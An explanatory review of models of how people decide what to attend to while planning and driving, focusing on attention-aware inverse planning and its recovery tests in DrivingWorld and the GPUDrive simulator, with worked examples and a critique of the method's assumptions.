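In Chen and colleagues' *just-in-time* model, a person starts with almost nothing in mind, which in a maze means only the dot, the goal and the central walls. They plan a route as if the rest of the grid were empty and imagine following it. Before each imagined move, they check the next square against the maze in front of them. If an obstacle is there, they add it to the construal and plan a new route from that point. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while may drop out of memory. Because the planning is partly random, the researchers run the model many times and count how often each obstacle is still in the construal at the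 end.

They compared this model with the best-fitting version of value-guided construal on the 2022 data. They also ran new experiments in which people saw a ball above a set of obstacles, predicted where it would land, and then had to recall where one of the obstacles had been. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people remembered or uncovered.

| What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
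|---|---|---|
| Remembered obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered obstacles, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Remembered obstacles, falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Remembered obstacles, falling ball, scenes where the models disagree | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The two models predict memory in the mazes almost equally well, and their predictions correlate at 0.95. The just-in-time model is much better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered, but that task favors it, because people had to discover the hidden obstacles one at a time, as the model assumes.

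The last row is the most informative because Chen and colleagues designed its scenes so that the models would make opposite predictions. They tested 50 people, keeping the model settings they had fitted in the earlier ball experiment. Participants predicted which of five sections of the floor the ball would land in. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles but would almost certainly have landed in the same section without them. It had about an even chance of hitting others, which would change the section if hit. Participants had better memory for the obstacles the ball was certain to hit, as the just-in-time model predicts. Value-guided construal predicts the opposite, because only the other obstacles affect the answer.

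This is strong evidence against value-guided construal as an account of how people predict a falling ball. It bears less directly on planning, because the participants were predicting an outcome and did not have to choose a route. Chen and colleagues also note that their displays were static, with one object to follow and only a few that mattered. Traffic differs in all these respects, and a driver on a familiar road may rely on past experience to decide what to think about. So neither model is well supported as a description of attention on a busy highway.

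The two models can also predict the same actions but different attention. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes, and a wall near the far end of the left one blocks it. Under value-guided construal, nearly everyone should have the wall in mind, since a plan that ignores it could lead into a dead end. Under the just-in-time model, people who first think of the left route find the wall and change their plan, while those who first think of the right route never consider the wall. Everyone goes right, and an observer who relies on value-guided construal would conclude that nearly all of them had the wall in mind. If the right route then closed, those who had never considered the left one might set off towards the dead end.

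### How an error in the model becomes a bias in the person

In other situations, the wrong model does affect the estimate of bias, because the bias term can absorb the effects of whatever the model leaves out. This happened with a person's history in the case of the notches, and something similar can happen with position.

Suppose that traffic cones usually stand next to parked cars that don't affect anyone's route, and that everyone's attention spreads as the spotlight model describes. Suppose also that value-guided construal predicts that drivers will notice a cone with probability 0.9 and the parked car next to it with probability 0.1. If the spotlight averages the two, drivers notice the cone only half the time, and they pass too close to it more often than value-guided construal predicts. To match their behaviour, an observer using that theory would have to lower the value of noticing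 cones by about 2.2 points. The observer would then report a bias against cones in drivers who have no particular tendency to ignore them.

Comparing drivers partly helps, because if the model is wrong in the same way for everyone, each estimate shifts by a similar amount and the difference between two drivers can still be meaningful. But people differ in the width of their spotlight and in the situations they are used to. A driver whose attention spreads widely would seem to have a stronger bias against cones than one with a narrow focus, even if neither treats cones differently from anything else.

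A better check is to observe the same driver where the cones stand alone. If the driver tends to overlook cones in general, the estimated bias should stay about the same, but if the parked cars were responsible, the bias should shrink or disappear.

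## How are attentional biases calculated from behaviour?

Banerjee and colleagues represent the strength of each attentional bias, such as a driver's tendency to overlook cones, as a numerical weight, which they estimate from recorded routes. They start with a forward model that predicts how a driver with a given set of weights would behave. They then search for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable.

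### Hiding objects from a competent driver

The model describes a scene as a set of objects, each with features such as location and speed, and $s[C]$ is the scene with only the objects in construal $C$ left in it. The driver's policy is

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \pi^*(a \mid s[C])$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy from which the model hides the other objects.

The reduced scene keeps only the interactions among the objects in it. Suppose a driver notices an ice patch but overlooks the parked car beside it. The driver expects that the ice may push them sideways, but only into empty space, so they may cross it just as someone who had missed the ice would. To find out which object the driver overlooked, the observer needs other scenes, such as one with a parked car on a dry road.

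In a small grid, dynamic programming can calculate the best plan for every construal exactly, by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This is too slow for realistic traffic, so Banerjee and colleagues instead use a single neural network already trained to drive in a simulator, and hide the vehicles outside the construal from it. To estimate how well a construal's plan works in the full scene, they have the network drive through it 40 times with those vehicles hidden and average the rewards.

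### Adding the bias

The value of representation, VOR, measures how sensible a construal is. To this Banerjee and colleagues add a bias function $H$, which is a weighted sum of features of the construal:

$$H_\lambda(s,C) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)$$

For ice, the feature $\phi_{\text{Ice}}$ is the number of visible ice patches in the construal, and the bias weight $\lambda_{\text{Ice}}$ is the number of points each patch adds to the bias. A negative weight makes the driver more likely to leave ice out. With weights of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars, a construal with two ice patches, one cone and one parked car has a bias of −20 + 10 + 0 = −10. Features can also be quantities other than counts. In the traffic simulator, one feature is the average angle between the driver's direction of travel and that of the vehicles in the construal.

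The probability of each construal is a softmax over the sum of the two terms:

$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s) = \frac{e^{\text{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)}}{\sum_{C'} e^{\text{VOR}(s,C') + H_\lambda(s,C')}}$$

*Attention-Aware Inverse Planning* cites *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* for this step, the study that used notched blocks to show that people stick with old construals. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the bias multiplies the odds that the VOR alone would give. A weight of −3 divides the odds of including a given ice patch by about 20 in every scene. That hardly matters if the odds were a million to one in favour, but if they were seven to one, the driver will usually miss the ice.

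### Two ice patches in DrivingWorld

Banerjee and colleagues built a small grid called DrivingWorld, in which a blue car has to reach a goal further up the road. On each turn the car can move up one cell, up two cells, or diagonally to the left or right.

| Event | Reward | Ends the trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving up one or two cells | −1 | No |
| Moving diagonally | −2 | No |
| Reaching the goal | +100 | Yes |
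| Hitting a traffic cone | −10 | No |
| Hitting a parked car or a wall | −100 | Yes |
| Leaving the grid | 0 | Yes |

Driving on ice has no penalty of its own, but with probability 0.4 the car slips to the left or right and may hit something. So how much an ice patch matters depends on what is next to it. With cones on both sides, a slip loses 10 points, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. With parked cars on both sides, a slip loses 100 points for the crash and another 100 because the car never reaches the goal, for an expected loss of about 80.

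In the paper's illustration, the road has two ice patches, and a driver with unlimited attention steers around both. A driver with a moderate bias against attending to ice, $\lambda_{\text{Ice}} = -10$, crosses the first patch and avoids the second. With a strong bias of −100, the driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. The expected losses above can explain this, since a bias of −10 outweighs a loss of 4 points but not one of 80, while a bias of −100 outweighs either.

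Both biased drivers also have a weight of 10 for cones. Keeping a cone in mind subtracts one point in the VOR, which leaves a net nine points in favour of including it. These drivers will almost certainly notice every cone, even one that could not affect their route.

### From a recorded trip to a bias weight

A recorded trip $\zeta$ is a list of states and the actions the driver took in them. The observer does not know which construal the driver had in mind, so the calculation considers them all:

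$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) \propto \sum_C \Big[\prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\,\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$$

For each construal, the product in square brackets multiplies the probabilities of the driver's actions under that construal's policy. The last factor is the probability that a driver with these bias weights would have formed that construal at the start of the trip. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for all construals gives the likelihood of the whole trip. The formula leaves out the probability of slipping. This doesn't affect which weights fit best, because the ice is equally slippery whatever the driver has in mind.

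If a construal's policy never takes a certain action, then observing that action even once rules out the construal, however well it fits the rest of the trip. The policy therefore needs some randomness to allow for people's occasional slips.

With several trips, the observer multiplies their likelihoods together and looks for the weights that make the product as large as possible:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \prod_n P(\zeta_n \mid \lambda)$$

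For DrivingWorld, Banerjee and colleagues use an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction raises the likelihood. For the traffic simulator, they use Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next weights to try based on how well earlier guesses did.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix weights each construal by $e^{\text{VOR}+H}$ but omits the division that turns these weights into probabilities. The equations in the main text imply this division. A reimplementation that followed the pseudocode literally would push the weight for ice up without limit, because raising it enlarges the term for every construal that includes ice.

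### A case worked by hand

Suppose a road has one ice patch, so there are only two construals. Attending to the ice has a VOR of 7 and ignoring it has a VOR of 5, with the cost of attention already subtracted. A driver who has the ice in mind makes a detour with probability 0.95, and one who does not makes the same detour with probability 0.05, for unrelated reasons. The observer sees three detours in ten trips. (All these numbers are invented.)

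Let $p$ be the probability that the driver attends to the ice on any given trip. The probability of a detour is then

$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9p$$

The likelihood is highest when this equals the observed rate of 0.3, which gives $p = 0.25/0.9$, or about 28%. With two construals, the softmax makes the logarithm of the odds of attention equal to the difference in VOR plus the bias weight:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (7-5) + \lambda_{\text{Ice}}$$

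The left side is about −0.96, so $\lambda_{\text{Ice}}$ is about −2.96. A driver with no bias (a weight of 0) would attend to the ice on 88% of trips and make the detour on 84% of trips. Making three detours in ten trips is about 1,600 times more probable with a weight of −2.96 than with a weight of 0.

So the driver almost certainly has some bias against ice, but ten trips are too few to estimate its strength precisely. A 95% confidence interval based on the likelihood runs from about −5.2 to −1.5. The driver would notice the ice on about 4% of trips at the low end and about 62% at the high end.

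Small samples can also produce infinite estimates. An unbiased driver would make the detour on all ten trips about 18% of the time. If that happens, no finite weight is the best fit, because raising the weight always improves the fit a little. Banerjee and colleagues call their procedure Bayesian inference in their conference slides, but the equations in the paper only maximise the likelihood. A fully Bayesian version would also include a prior probability for each weight. If the prior made very large weights improbable, ten detours out of ten would give a moderate estimate with wide uncertainty.

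### When very different weights predict the same behaviour

Now suppose there is a steep drop beside the ice, and the difference in VOR is 50 instead of 2. A driver with a weight of −3 attends to the ice on practically every trip. So does a driver with a weight of −30, who overlooks it about once in 485 million trips. Both make the detour 95% of the time, so no realistic number of trips on this road would be enough to distinguish them.

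| Bias weight for ice | Detours when the VOR difference is 2 | Detours when the VOR difference is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 95% |
| −3 | 29% | 95% |
| −30 | 5% | 95% |
| −100 | 5% | 5% |

An observer can estimate a weight precisely only from a scene where the weight roughly cancels the difference in VOR. On the first road, this holds for weights between about −5 and 1, where the chance of noticing the ice goes from 5% to 95%. On the road with the drop, it holds between about −53 and −47. Outside a road's range, the observer learns only whether the weight is above or below it, and so should watch drivers in scenes with different stakes. This is also one reason why Banerjee and colleagues find it harder to recover a bias about parked cars, where mistakes are so serious, than one about cones.

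*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* distinguishes structural identifiability, which is identifiability in principle, from practical identifiability. A structurally identifiable parameter may still be hard to estimate because the data are scarce or noisy, or because the parameter barely affects them. Telling the weights −3 and −30 apart on the road with the drop is a practical problem of this kind, because their predictions do differ, but only by about two parts in a billion.

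In DrivingWorld, a driver's biases also can't be fully determined from behaviour if the penalty for attention is unknown. Suppose that keeping any object in mind takes two points from a particular driver instead of the usual one. Every object that a driver can overlook is an ice patch, a cone or a parked car, so the extra penalty has exactly the same effect as lowering all three bias weights by one. No amount of data can distinguish a driver who finds attention generally tiring from one with an equal bias against all three kinds of object. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the penalty at one point per object. The differences between a driver's weights don't depend on that choice, so the conclusion that someone neglects ice more than cones is safer than the conclusion that they neglect both.

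### A tendency to overlook ice and overlooking it now

A weight of −2.96 describes what a driver tends to do over many trips. It doesn't settle whether that driver has noticed the ice on this trip. Banerjee and colleagues estimate only the weights, but Bayes' rule gives the probability of each current construal from the same quantities:

$$P(C \mid \zeta, \lambda) = \frac{\big[\prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)\big]\,\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)}{\sum_{C'} \big[\prod_t \pi_{C'}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]\,\pi_\lambda(C' \mid s_1)}$$

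The product can include only the driver's actions so far, so an observer can update the answer during a trip. Before the driver from the worked example has done anything, the probability that they have the ice in mind is 28%. If they then make the detour, it rises to 0.95 × 0.28 / 0.30, or about 88%, so even someone who usually overlooks ice has very probably noticed it when they steer around it. If they drive straight across, the probability falls to about 2%.

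The tendency still affects how the observer should interpret each action. If an unbiased driver crosses the same patch, the probability that they had noticed the ice is 28%, compared with 2% for the biased driver. An unbiased driver nearly always notices the ice, so their crossing is more likely to be one of the rare times when they saw it and went ahead anyway.

### What the weight means

The model adds the bias to the VOR, so a count-based weight is in units of reward per object. A DrivingWorld driver with a weight of −10 for ice forms construals as if keeping one ice patch in mind were as bad as hitting a cone. The weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so −10 represents a much weaker bias in a game with a 100-point goal than in one with a 5-point goal.

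The weight also depends on how noisily people choose construals. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1, the value Ho and colleagues used, would change the weight for the three detours in ten trips from −2.96 to about −2.10, because a smaller bias is then enough to explain the same behaviour.

A nonzero weight isn't necessarily a fault in the driver. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of someone who has driven a lot in North Dakota and has learned to look out for ice, while someone from southern California may be less inclined to look for it, or may even tend to ignore it. They also mention objects that naturally stand out, such as an orange traffic cone or a red sports car.

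Research on visual attention supports this broad view of where biases come from. According to *Guidance of attention by statistical learning when multiple guidance mechanisms compete*, psychologists long explained attention by people's goals and by how much things stand out, and more recently added what a person has attended to before. In the model, the VOR covers goals, and the bias function has to cover the other two. *The Attention Habit II*, a review of this third influence, reports that repeatedly selecting something can create a lasting bias towards it, even without reward or punishment. Some of that bias is involuntary and can draw attention away from what a person has been told to look for. A weight estimated from routes doesn't distinguish a driver who notices cones because they are orange from one who notices them because of years spent driving past roadworks.

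In principle, an ideal planner would gain nothing from the North Dakotan's habit, because the VOR already reflects exactly how much each ice patch matters. But a real driver has to decide where to look before knowing where the ice is, and so can't calculate the VOR first. On North Dakota roads, a habit of checking for ice is a fairly good substitute that takes little effort. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* makes a related argument about actions. In its model, people plan with the help of a default policy that pulls them towards their usual actions. This makes planning easier when circumstances are stable, but it also produces habits that can be hard to overcome. The North Dakotan's habit would be similarly unhelpful on a summer holiday in Arizona, where it would take attention away from other hazards.

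### What the observer has to assume

The method takes the driver's reward function as known, so a mistake about the rewards changes the estimated weight. In the worked example, the VOR difference of 2 comes from assumptions about how much the driver minds a skid. If the true difference were 0 and the chances of a detour stayed the same, the estimated weight would be −0.96, about a third as strong.

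The method also assumes that drivers understand the objects they notice. A construal either includes the ice, with its true 0.4 chance of a slip, or excludes it. A Californian who sees the ice but thinks it is harmless will cross it like someone who never saw it, so the observer will infer a bias against noticing ice. Pointing out the ice would do little to help this driver, who needs to be told that it is slippery.

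Another assumption is that the driver forms one construal at the start of a trip and keeps it to the end. But a driver might head for the ice, notice it late and swerve. Suppose a driver who had the ice in mind all along would make the first move with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.95, while a driver who never noticed it would make them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0475 for either driver, so the trip doesn't change the odds between the two construals, even though the swerve clearly shows that the driver noticed the ice late. Ho and colleagues' version with changing construals could represent this, but it has to consider every combination of a state and a construal. With seven objects there are 128 possible construals, and so 128 times as many combinations as states.

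The assumption could also distort the weights. When Chen and colleagues ran their just-in-time model on 40 randomly generated grids, it represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal did. If people plan that way, and leaving out those objects changes their routes, the observer may infer a bias against every kind of object.

Multiplying the likelihoods of separate trips assumes that the driver forms a new construal each time. The experiments with notched blocks suggest otherwise. If a driver noticed the ice on one trip and remembered it for the next two, the three detours reflect one discovery, and the interval from −5.2 to −1.5 is too narrow.

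Finally, the method's designers have to choose the features in advance. This makes the results easier to interpret and requires less data, but the method can find only the biases its designers thought to include. For example, if all cones share a single weight, a driver who spots them by day and misses them at night would get a weight somewhere in between, which would overstate the danger at noon and understate it after dark. Banerjee and colleagues suggest learning the features from data when data is plentiful and interpretability matters less.

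## How well does the method recover biases that are known in advance?

Nobody knows a real driver's true bias weight for ice, so an estimate of it can't be checked directly. Researchers can instead run a *parameter recovery* test, in which they choose some weights, simulate drivers who have them, estimate the weights from the simulated routes, and compare the estimates with the original weights. Banerjee and colleagues describe these steps in their conference slides. They ran the test once on the DrivingWorld grid and once in a simulator that replays real traffic.

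### A thousand drivers on a grid

For DrivingWorld, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and gave each one random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Every driver made five trips on each of 25 road layouts and formed a new construal for each trip. The method estimated all three weights from each driver's 125 routes.

The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but those for parked cars poorly. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 when the estimates account for all the variation in the true weights and 0 when they account for none. Their explanation for the poor result is that ignoring parked cars has such bad consequences that the value of representing them outweighs the bias.

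If a parked car is directly in the way, noticing it is worth about 200 points, because a crash also keeps the driver from reaching the goal. That advantage remains large even with a weight of −50, so every driver in the test steers around the car. If the car is well out of the way, overlooking it doesn't change the route. In both cases, drivers with very different weights behave identically.

Suppose the parked car is on one side of an ice patch that the driver has in mind. If slips to the left and right are equally likely, the chance of sliding into the car is 0.2, so the expected loss is about 40 points. Attention takes one point off this, so drivers with weights below about −39, the lowest 11% of the range, will usually overlook the car, and the others will usually notice it. A cone directly in the way has a penalty of only 10 points, so the dividing line is at about −9, much nearer the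 middle of the range.

The method is therefore least accurate for the objects that are most dangerous to overlook. However, the drivers it can't tell apart all avoid a parked car in their path, which makes the inaccuracy less alarming. The inaccuracy also depends on the range of weights tested. A driver with a weight of −250 would keep hitting parked cars and would be easy to identify, but the test included no such driver.

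### What R² can and can't show

The same dividing lines show that R² can be fairly high even when the estimates are crude. Suppose an observer learns only whether a driver's cone weight is above or below −9, and guesses the middle of that part of the range. The guess is always either −29.5 or 20.5, so the observer can't tell a weight of 0 from one of 50, but R² would still be 0.73. For parked cars, with the line at −39, it would be 0.29. These figures come from simplified scenes, not the experiment, but R² in the experiment was also higher for cones than for parked cars.

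R² also depends on how much the drivers differ. If the estimates were typically off by 5 points, R² would be about 0.97 for weights spread evenly between −50 and 50. But real drivers' weights might vary much less, say with a standard deviation of 3 points. An error of 5 points would then be larger than most of the differences between drivers. Since nobody has measured how widely people's weights vary, good recovery over a range of 100 points doesn't show that the method could rank real drivers.

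### Replaying real traffic

The second test used GPUDrive (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024), a simulator designed for training and studying driving agents. It can run over a million simulation steps per second, and it reconstructs scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo.

Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built the dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, by searching a much larger body of recordings for moments when road users affected each other, such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. It contains 574 hours of traffic from six American cities, which they also cut into scenes of about nine seconds. It records each road user's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second.

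Banerjee and colleagues picked ten of these scenes by hand, favouring ones where a driver had to yield, merge or change lanes. In each, a simulated driver controlled one vehicle, called the *ego* vehicle, and all the others followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to it. If the ego vehicle cut in front of a car whose real driver would have braked, the replayed car would keep going. This probably exaggerates how dangerous it is to overlook some vehicles.

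### A trained driver that sees one other vehicle

The ego driver was a neural network from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). It learned by *self-play*, in which copies of the same network controlled up to 64 vehicles in a scene and improved by trial and error. A vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The network had no memory and could see other vehicles only within 50 metres.

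In 10,000 scenes the network had not trained on, the vehicles reached their goals 99.8% of the time, though many started right beside their goal. The network still crashes about once every 30 minutes of driving, far more often than a human does. Cornelisse and colleagues also say it is unclear how closely the network resembles real road users, since they trained it to reach goals safely and not to imitate people.

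Banerjee and colleagues simulated limited attention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In one highway scene, the ego vehicle has to pass a car ahead. When only that car is visible to the network, the ego vehicle goes round it much as it does when all the vehicles are visible. When only a car behind is visible, the ego vehicle drives straight towards the goal and crashes.

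The ten scenes had 166 such one-vehicle construals in total, and the researchers evaluated each with 40 runs. Because every construal contains exactly one vehicle, they all have the same one-point attention cost, which cancels out of the probability of choosing a construal:

$$\frac{e^{V(s,\pi_C)-1+H_\lambda(s,C)}}{\sum_{C'} e^{V(s,\pi_{C'})-1+H_\lambda(s,C')}} = \frac{e^{V(s,\pi_C)+H_\lambda(s,C)}}{\sum_{C'} e^{V(s,\pi_{C'})+H_\lambda(s,C')}}$$

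This test leaves out the central trade-off in value-guided construal, between a better plan and a simpler picture of the scene. The simulated driver chooses which vehicle to notice but not how many. A person merging between two cars needs to think about both, but no simulated driver in this test could.

Evaluating every combination of vehicles would take too much computing. A scene with 17 other vehicles has 131,072 possible construals, and evaluating all of them for ten such scenes would take about eleven months at the speed the researchers report. Evaluating only pairs of vehicles would take about eight hours, so the missing test seems feasible if it is limited to pairs.

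Biases are also easier to recover when rewards are small, because the stakes then rarely outweigh them in the way they do for parked cars in DrivingWorld. If the test kept the scale from the network's training, a trip that reaches the goal safely is worth 1.75 points more than one that ends in a single crash. Suppose that only one of 17 vehicles matters, and that attending to any of the others leads to that crash. An unbiased driver would then notice the important vehicle only about 26% of the time, because 1.75 points is a small difference in the softmax. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise this to over 99.99%. An unbiased person who misses the one important vehicle three times out of four is implausible, so a study of people would need to set the reward scale from data.

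### Three biases about motion

The biases in DrivingWorld concern types of object, while those in GPUDrive concern the positions and motion of other vehicles at the start of a trip. Banerjee and colleagues chose these vehicle features because earlier research had linked motion perception to how well drivers notice hazards.

| Feature | What it measures | Example of a low value | Example of a high value |
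|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from ego heading | Angle between the ego vehicle's heading and the direction in which the other vehicle lies | A car straight ahead | A car directly behind |
| Relative heading | Angle between the two vehicles' headings | A car going the same way | An oncoming car |
| Deviation from ego collision | Whether the two vehicles are getting closer or farther apart, on a scale from −1 to 1 | According to the description, a car moving away | According to the description, a car approaching |

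A driver with a negative weight on the first feature tends to notice vehicles ahead and neglect those behind. The features are averages over all the vehicles in the construal, so when there is only one vehicle, they are just that vehicle's values.

For the collision feature, the formula in the paper contradicts the description. The formula multiplies the other vehicle's relative velocity by its relative position, using the dot product:

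$$(V_i - V_e)\cdot(Pos_i - Pos_e)$$

Here $i$ is the other vehicle and $e$ the ego vehicle. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead and driving 5 metres per second slower. Its relative position is +30 and its relative velocity is −5, so the formula gives −150. According to the description, the result should be positive because the vehicles are getting closer. The recovery test works with either sign, as long as the simulation and the estimation use the same one. But anyone who applied the printed formula to real drivers and interpreted the weights according to the description would confuse people who watch for approaching vehicles with people who ignore them.

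The choice of scenes also determines which of these weights can be estimated from the data. If all the traffic on a highway goes the same way, relative heading is nearly zero for every vehicle, so its weight has almost no effect on which vehicle the driver notices. An observer can learn about that bias only from scenes where some vehicles are turning, crossing or oncoming.

### Twelve minutes of driving

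The researchers simulated 215 drivers, each with three random weights. For every driver they drew eight construals in each of the ten scenes, which gave 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving. They report that the method reliably recovered the weights.

They chose 12 minutes after testing between 10 trips (1.5 minutes) and 500 trips (75 minutes) of data, with 30 sets of weights. The average squared error levelled off at around 80 trips, which is better understood as a point of diminishing returns than as a minimum. For many estimators, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. Going from 10 trips to 80 would then remove seven eighths of the original error, and going from 80 to 500 could remove at most the last eighth, so a graph of the error would look nearly flat after 80 trips even though the estimates were still improving.

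Twelve minutes of selected scenes also reveals more about a driver's attention than twelve minutes of a commute. Ettinger and colleagues point out that vehicles mostly drive straight at a constant speed, which reveals little about what their drivers have noticed. Collecting 80 informative moments from one person's everyday driving could take many hours. Each driver in the test also met the same ten scenes eight times without remembering them, whereas a person would soon learn where the dangerous car was.

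The method is fast enough for research. Banerjee and colleagues say that the driving network has to be trained only once, which takes less than a day. Evaluating the 166 construals took an hour on one graphics processor in a computing cluster, and estimating one driver's weights then took about three and a half minutes on a laptop. Each new scene needs about six minutes of preparation, so a car could not use the method to interpret a nine-second scene as it happens. The researchers say that running more of the calculations in parallel would speed up both steps.

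### The same model on both sides

Both tests used behaviour simulated with the same model that the estimator assumes. The simulated drivers chose construals by the estimator's formula, kept them for the whole trip, and steered with the same policy. So the tests show that the estimator works when its assumptions are true, and that the scenes contain enough information to recover the biases. They can't show whether people behave this way, because the results would be the same even if people's attention had nothing to do with the value of representation.

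Banerjee and colleagues did not run the harder test of simulating drivers who violate the method's assumptions. Researchers could simulate drivers who have no bias but whose attention spreads to nearby objects, as in the spotlight model, or who notice things only as their imagined route reaches them, as in the just-in-time model. Any weights the estimator found would be false, and their size would indicate how far to distrust small weights estimated from people.

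The method also assumes that people drive like the driving network, which the recovery test can't check. The method multiplies the probabilities of about 90 actions in each nine-second trip, so small differences in driving style compound. Suppose a person brakes more gently than the network, and this makes each action 5% more probable under the wrong construal than under the right one. Over 90 actions, the odds in favour of the wrong construal grow by a factor of $1.05^{90}$, or about 81. The simulated drivers could not cause this problem, because the same network generated and evaluated their actions.

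Banerjee and colleagues used the human driving in the Waymo recordings only for the surrounding traffic. One reason is that the dataset records the paths of vehicles but not how their drivers used the wheel and pedals. This problem seems solvable, since Kazemkhani and colleagues include a simplified vehicle model that lets researchers work out the steering and acceleration from a recorded path. A bigger problem is that the dataset follows each road user for only about seven seconds on average, while the method needs around 12 minutes from the same driver. Researchers might therefore be able to use the recordings to find a bias that most drivers share, but not to learn much about any one driver.

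### A test on human drivers

No published study seems to have fitted attention-aware inverse planning to human drivers. The closest is *Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026), which used a different model to study 18 people in a realistic driving simulator. It used their glances, speed and pupil size to estimate how much each person valued a secondary task, such as using a system in the car, relative to the harm to their driving. The model detected distraction better than a common rule based on glances longer than two seconds. Some people were very cautious, while others gave the secondary task more weight even when they were highly distracted.

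This is encouraging because it suggests that stable differences in attention may be measurable in a simulator. But *Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* treats those differences as preferences, and it concerns whether people attend to the road or to something else. It doesn't estimate which vehicles or hazards a person tends to overlook, or use the value of representation to decide which ones they should have noticed.

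Researchers could test this directly in a driving simulator, paying participants by a published points scheme so that the drivers' goals are roughly known. Each person would drive through about 160 different short scenes, or 24 minutes in all. The researchers would estimate the person's weights from half of the scenes and use those weights to predict the person's routes in the other half. They would need scenes where overlooking a vehicle changes what a driver does, because people in the maze experiments took nearly the same routes despite noticing different obstacles.

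Personal weights should predict the remaining trips better than two simpler models do. One uses a single set of weights for everybody, and the other captures each person's usual speed and following distance but leaves out attention. If personal weights don't predict better than both, the data provide no evidence of individual attentional biases of this kind.

Training could give people a bias that is roughly known in advance. One group might first practise in traffic where danger usually comes from behind, and another in traffic where it usually comes from ahead. The experiments with notched blocks suggest that such practice can change what people notice. The researchers could then predict which way the groups' weights should differ, but not by how much.

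To check that the weights reflect attention, the researchers could highlight a vehicle that the model predicts a driver will miss. The highlight should often change the route if the driver would otherwise have overlooked the vehicle, but it should make little difference if the driver would have seen it and considered it harmless. On other trips, the researchers could stop the simulator without warning and ask the driver which vehicles were nearby.

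Eye tracking could provide a further check. Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026) combined it with response times in *Now or never* to study how people decide when to merge onto a highway. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists several public datasets of drivers' gaze, including one with 74 eye-tracked driving sequences. To check the method against these datasets, researchers would first have to rebuild the scenes in a simulator, because the method needs to calculate how each drive would have gone if the driver had noticed something else.

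## Why does ignoring attention mislead estimates of what a person wants?

An observer who ignores what people have in mind can misjudge what they want. Rane and colleagues give the example of someone who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. The person may not have noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes they did might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning can misinterpret an oversight in a way few human observers would, because it assumes that the person has seen everything. If somebody stands in a bike lane they haven't noticed, the method has to change its estimate of what they want or how erratically they act.

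### How an oversight turns into a preference

Suppose waiting in the bike lane is worth 2 points more than waiting on the pavement, because the crossing is shorter. But it also carries a 10% chance of a collision, which would lose the person 100 points. (These numbers are invented, and $\beta$ is 1.) Someone who is thinking about the bicycles weighs the 2 points against an expected loss of 10, and would wait there about once in 3,000 crossings. Someone who has overlooked them considers only the 2 points, and would wait there 88% of the time.

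An observer who assumes full awareness and sees the 88% has to find a collision penalty $c$ that explains it:

$$2 - 0.1c = 2$$

The answer is 0, so the person seems not to mind being hit. If the observer also values the shorter crossing at 1 point instead of 2, the left side becomes $1 - 0.1c$ and the answer is −10, so the person seems to gain 10 points from a collision. The one-point error shifts the collision estimate by ten points because a collision happens only one time in ten. Watching the person for longer would only make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

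If the observer already knows that a collision would lose the person 100 points, the remaining explanation is noise. The softmax rule never gives the worse of two options more than an even chance, so $\beta = 0$ fits best. The observer then models the person as acting at random, as likely to walk into traffic as to wait for a gap. When the harm comes later, the observer can also lower the discount rate, which makes the person look short-sighted.

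The same error can occur whenever people lack information. Rane and colleagues mention a driver who starts to merge without seeing a car in the blind spot. A braking system should not treat the merge as evidence that the driver wants to hit the car. Rane and colleagues also mention people who don't apply for government support because they have never heard of it, and who could easily seem uninterested.

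### A driver who seems to like ice

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a reward function could reproduce the behaviour of an inattentive driver. They simulated 100 trips in one DrivingWorld scene by a driver whose bias weights were −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars. They then fitted models that assumed the driver was fully aware of the scene.

These models started from the driver's true reward function, which makes the task easier than usual. The researchers allowed for two extra rewards, one for driving on any ice patch and one for driving on ice between cones. They also fitted the discount rate, the share of actions the driver picks completely at random, and $\beta$. They then simulated 100 new trips with the best-fitting settings.

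The new trips were much noisier than the originals, and some never reached the goal. The original driver had used two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first and largely avoided the second.

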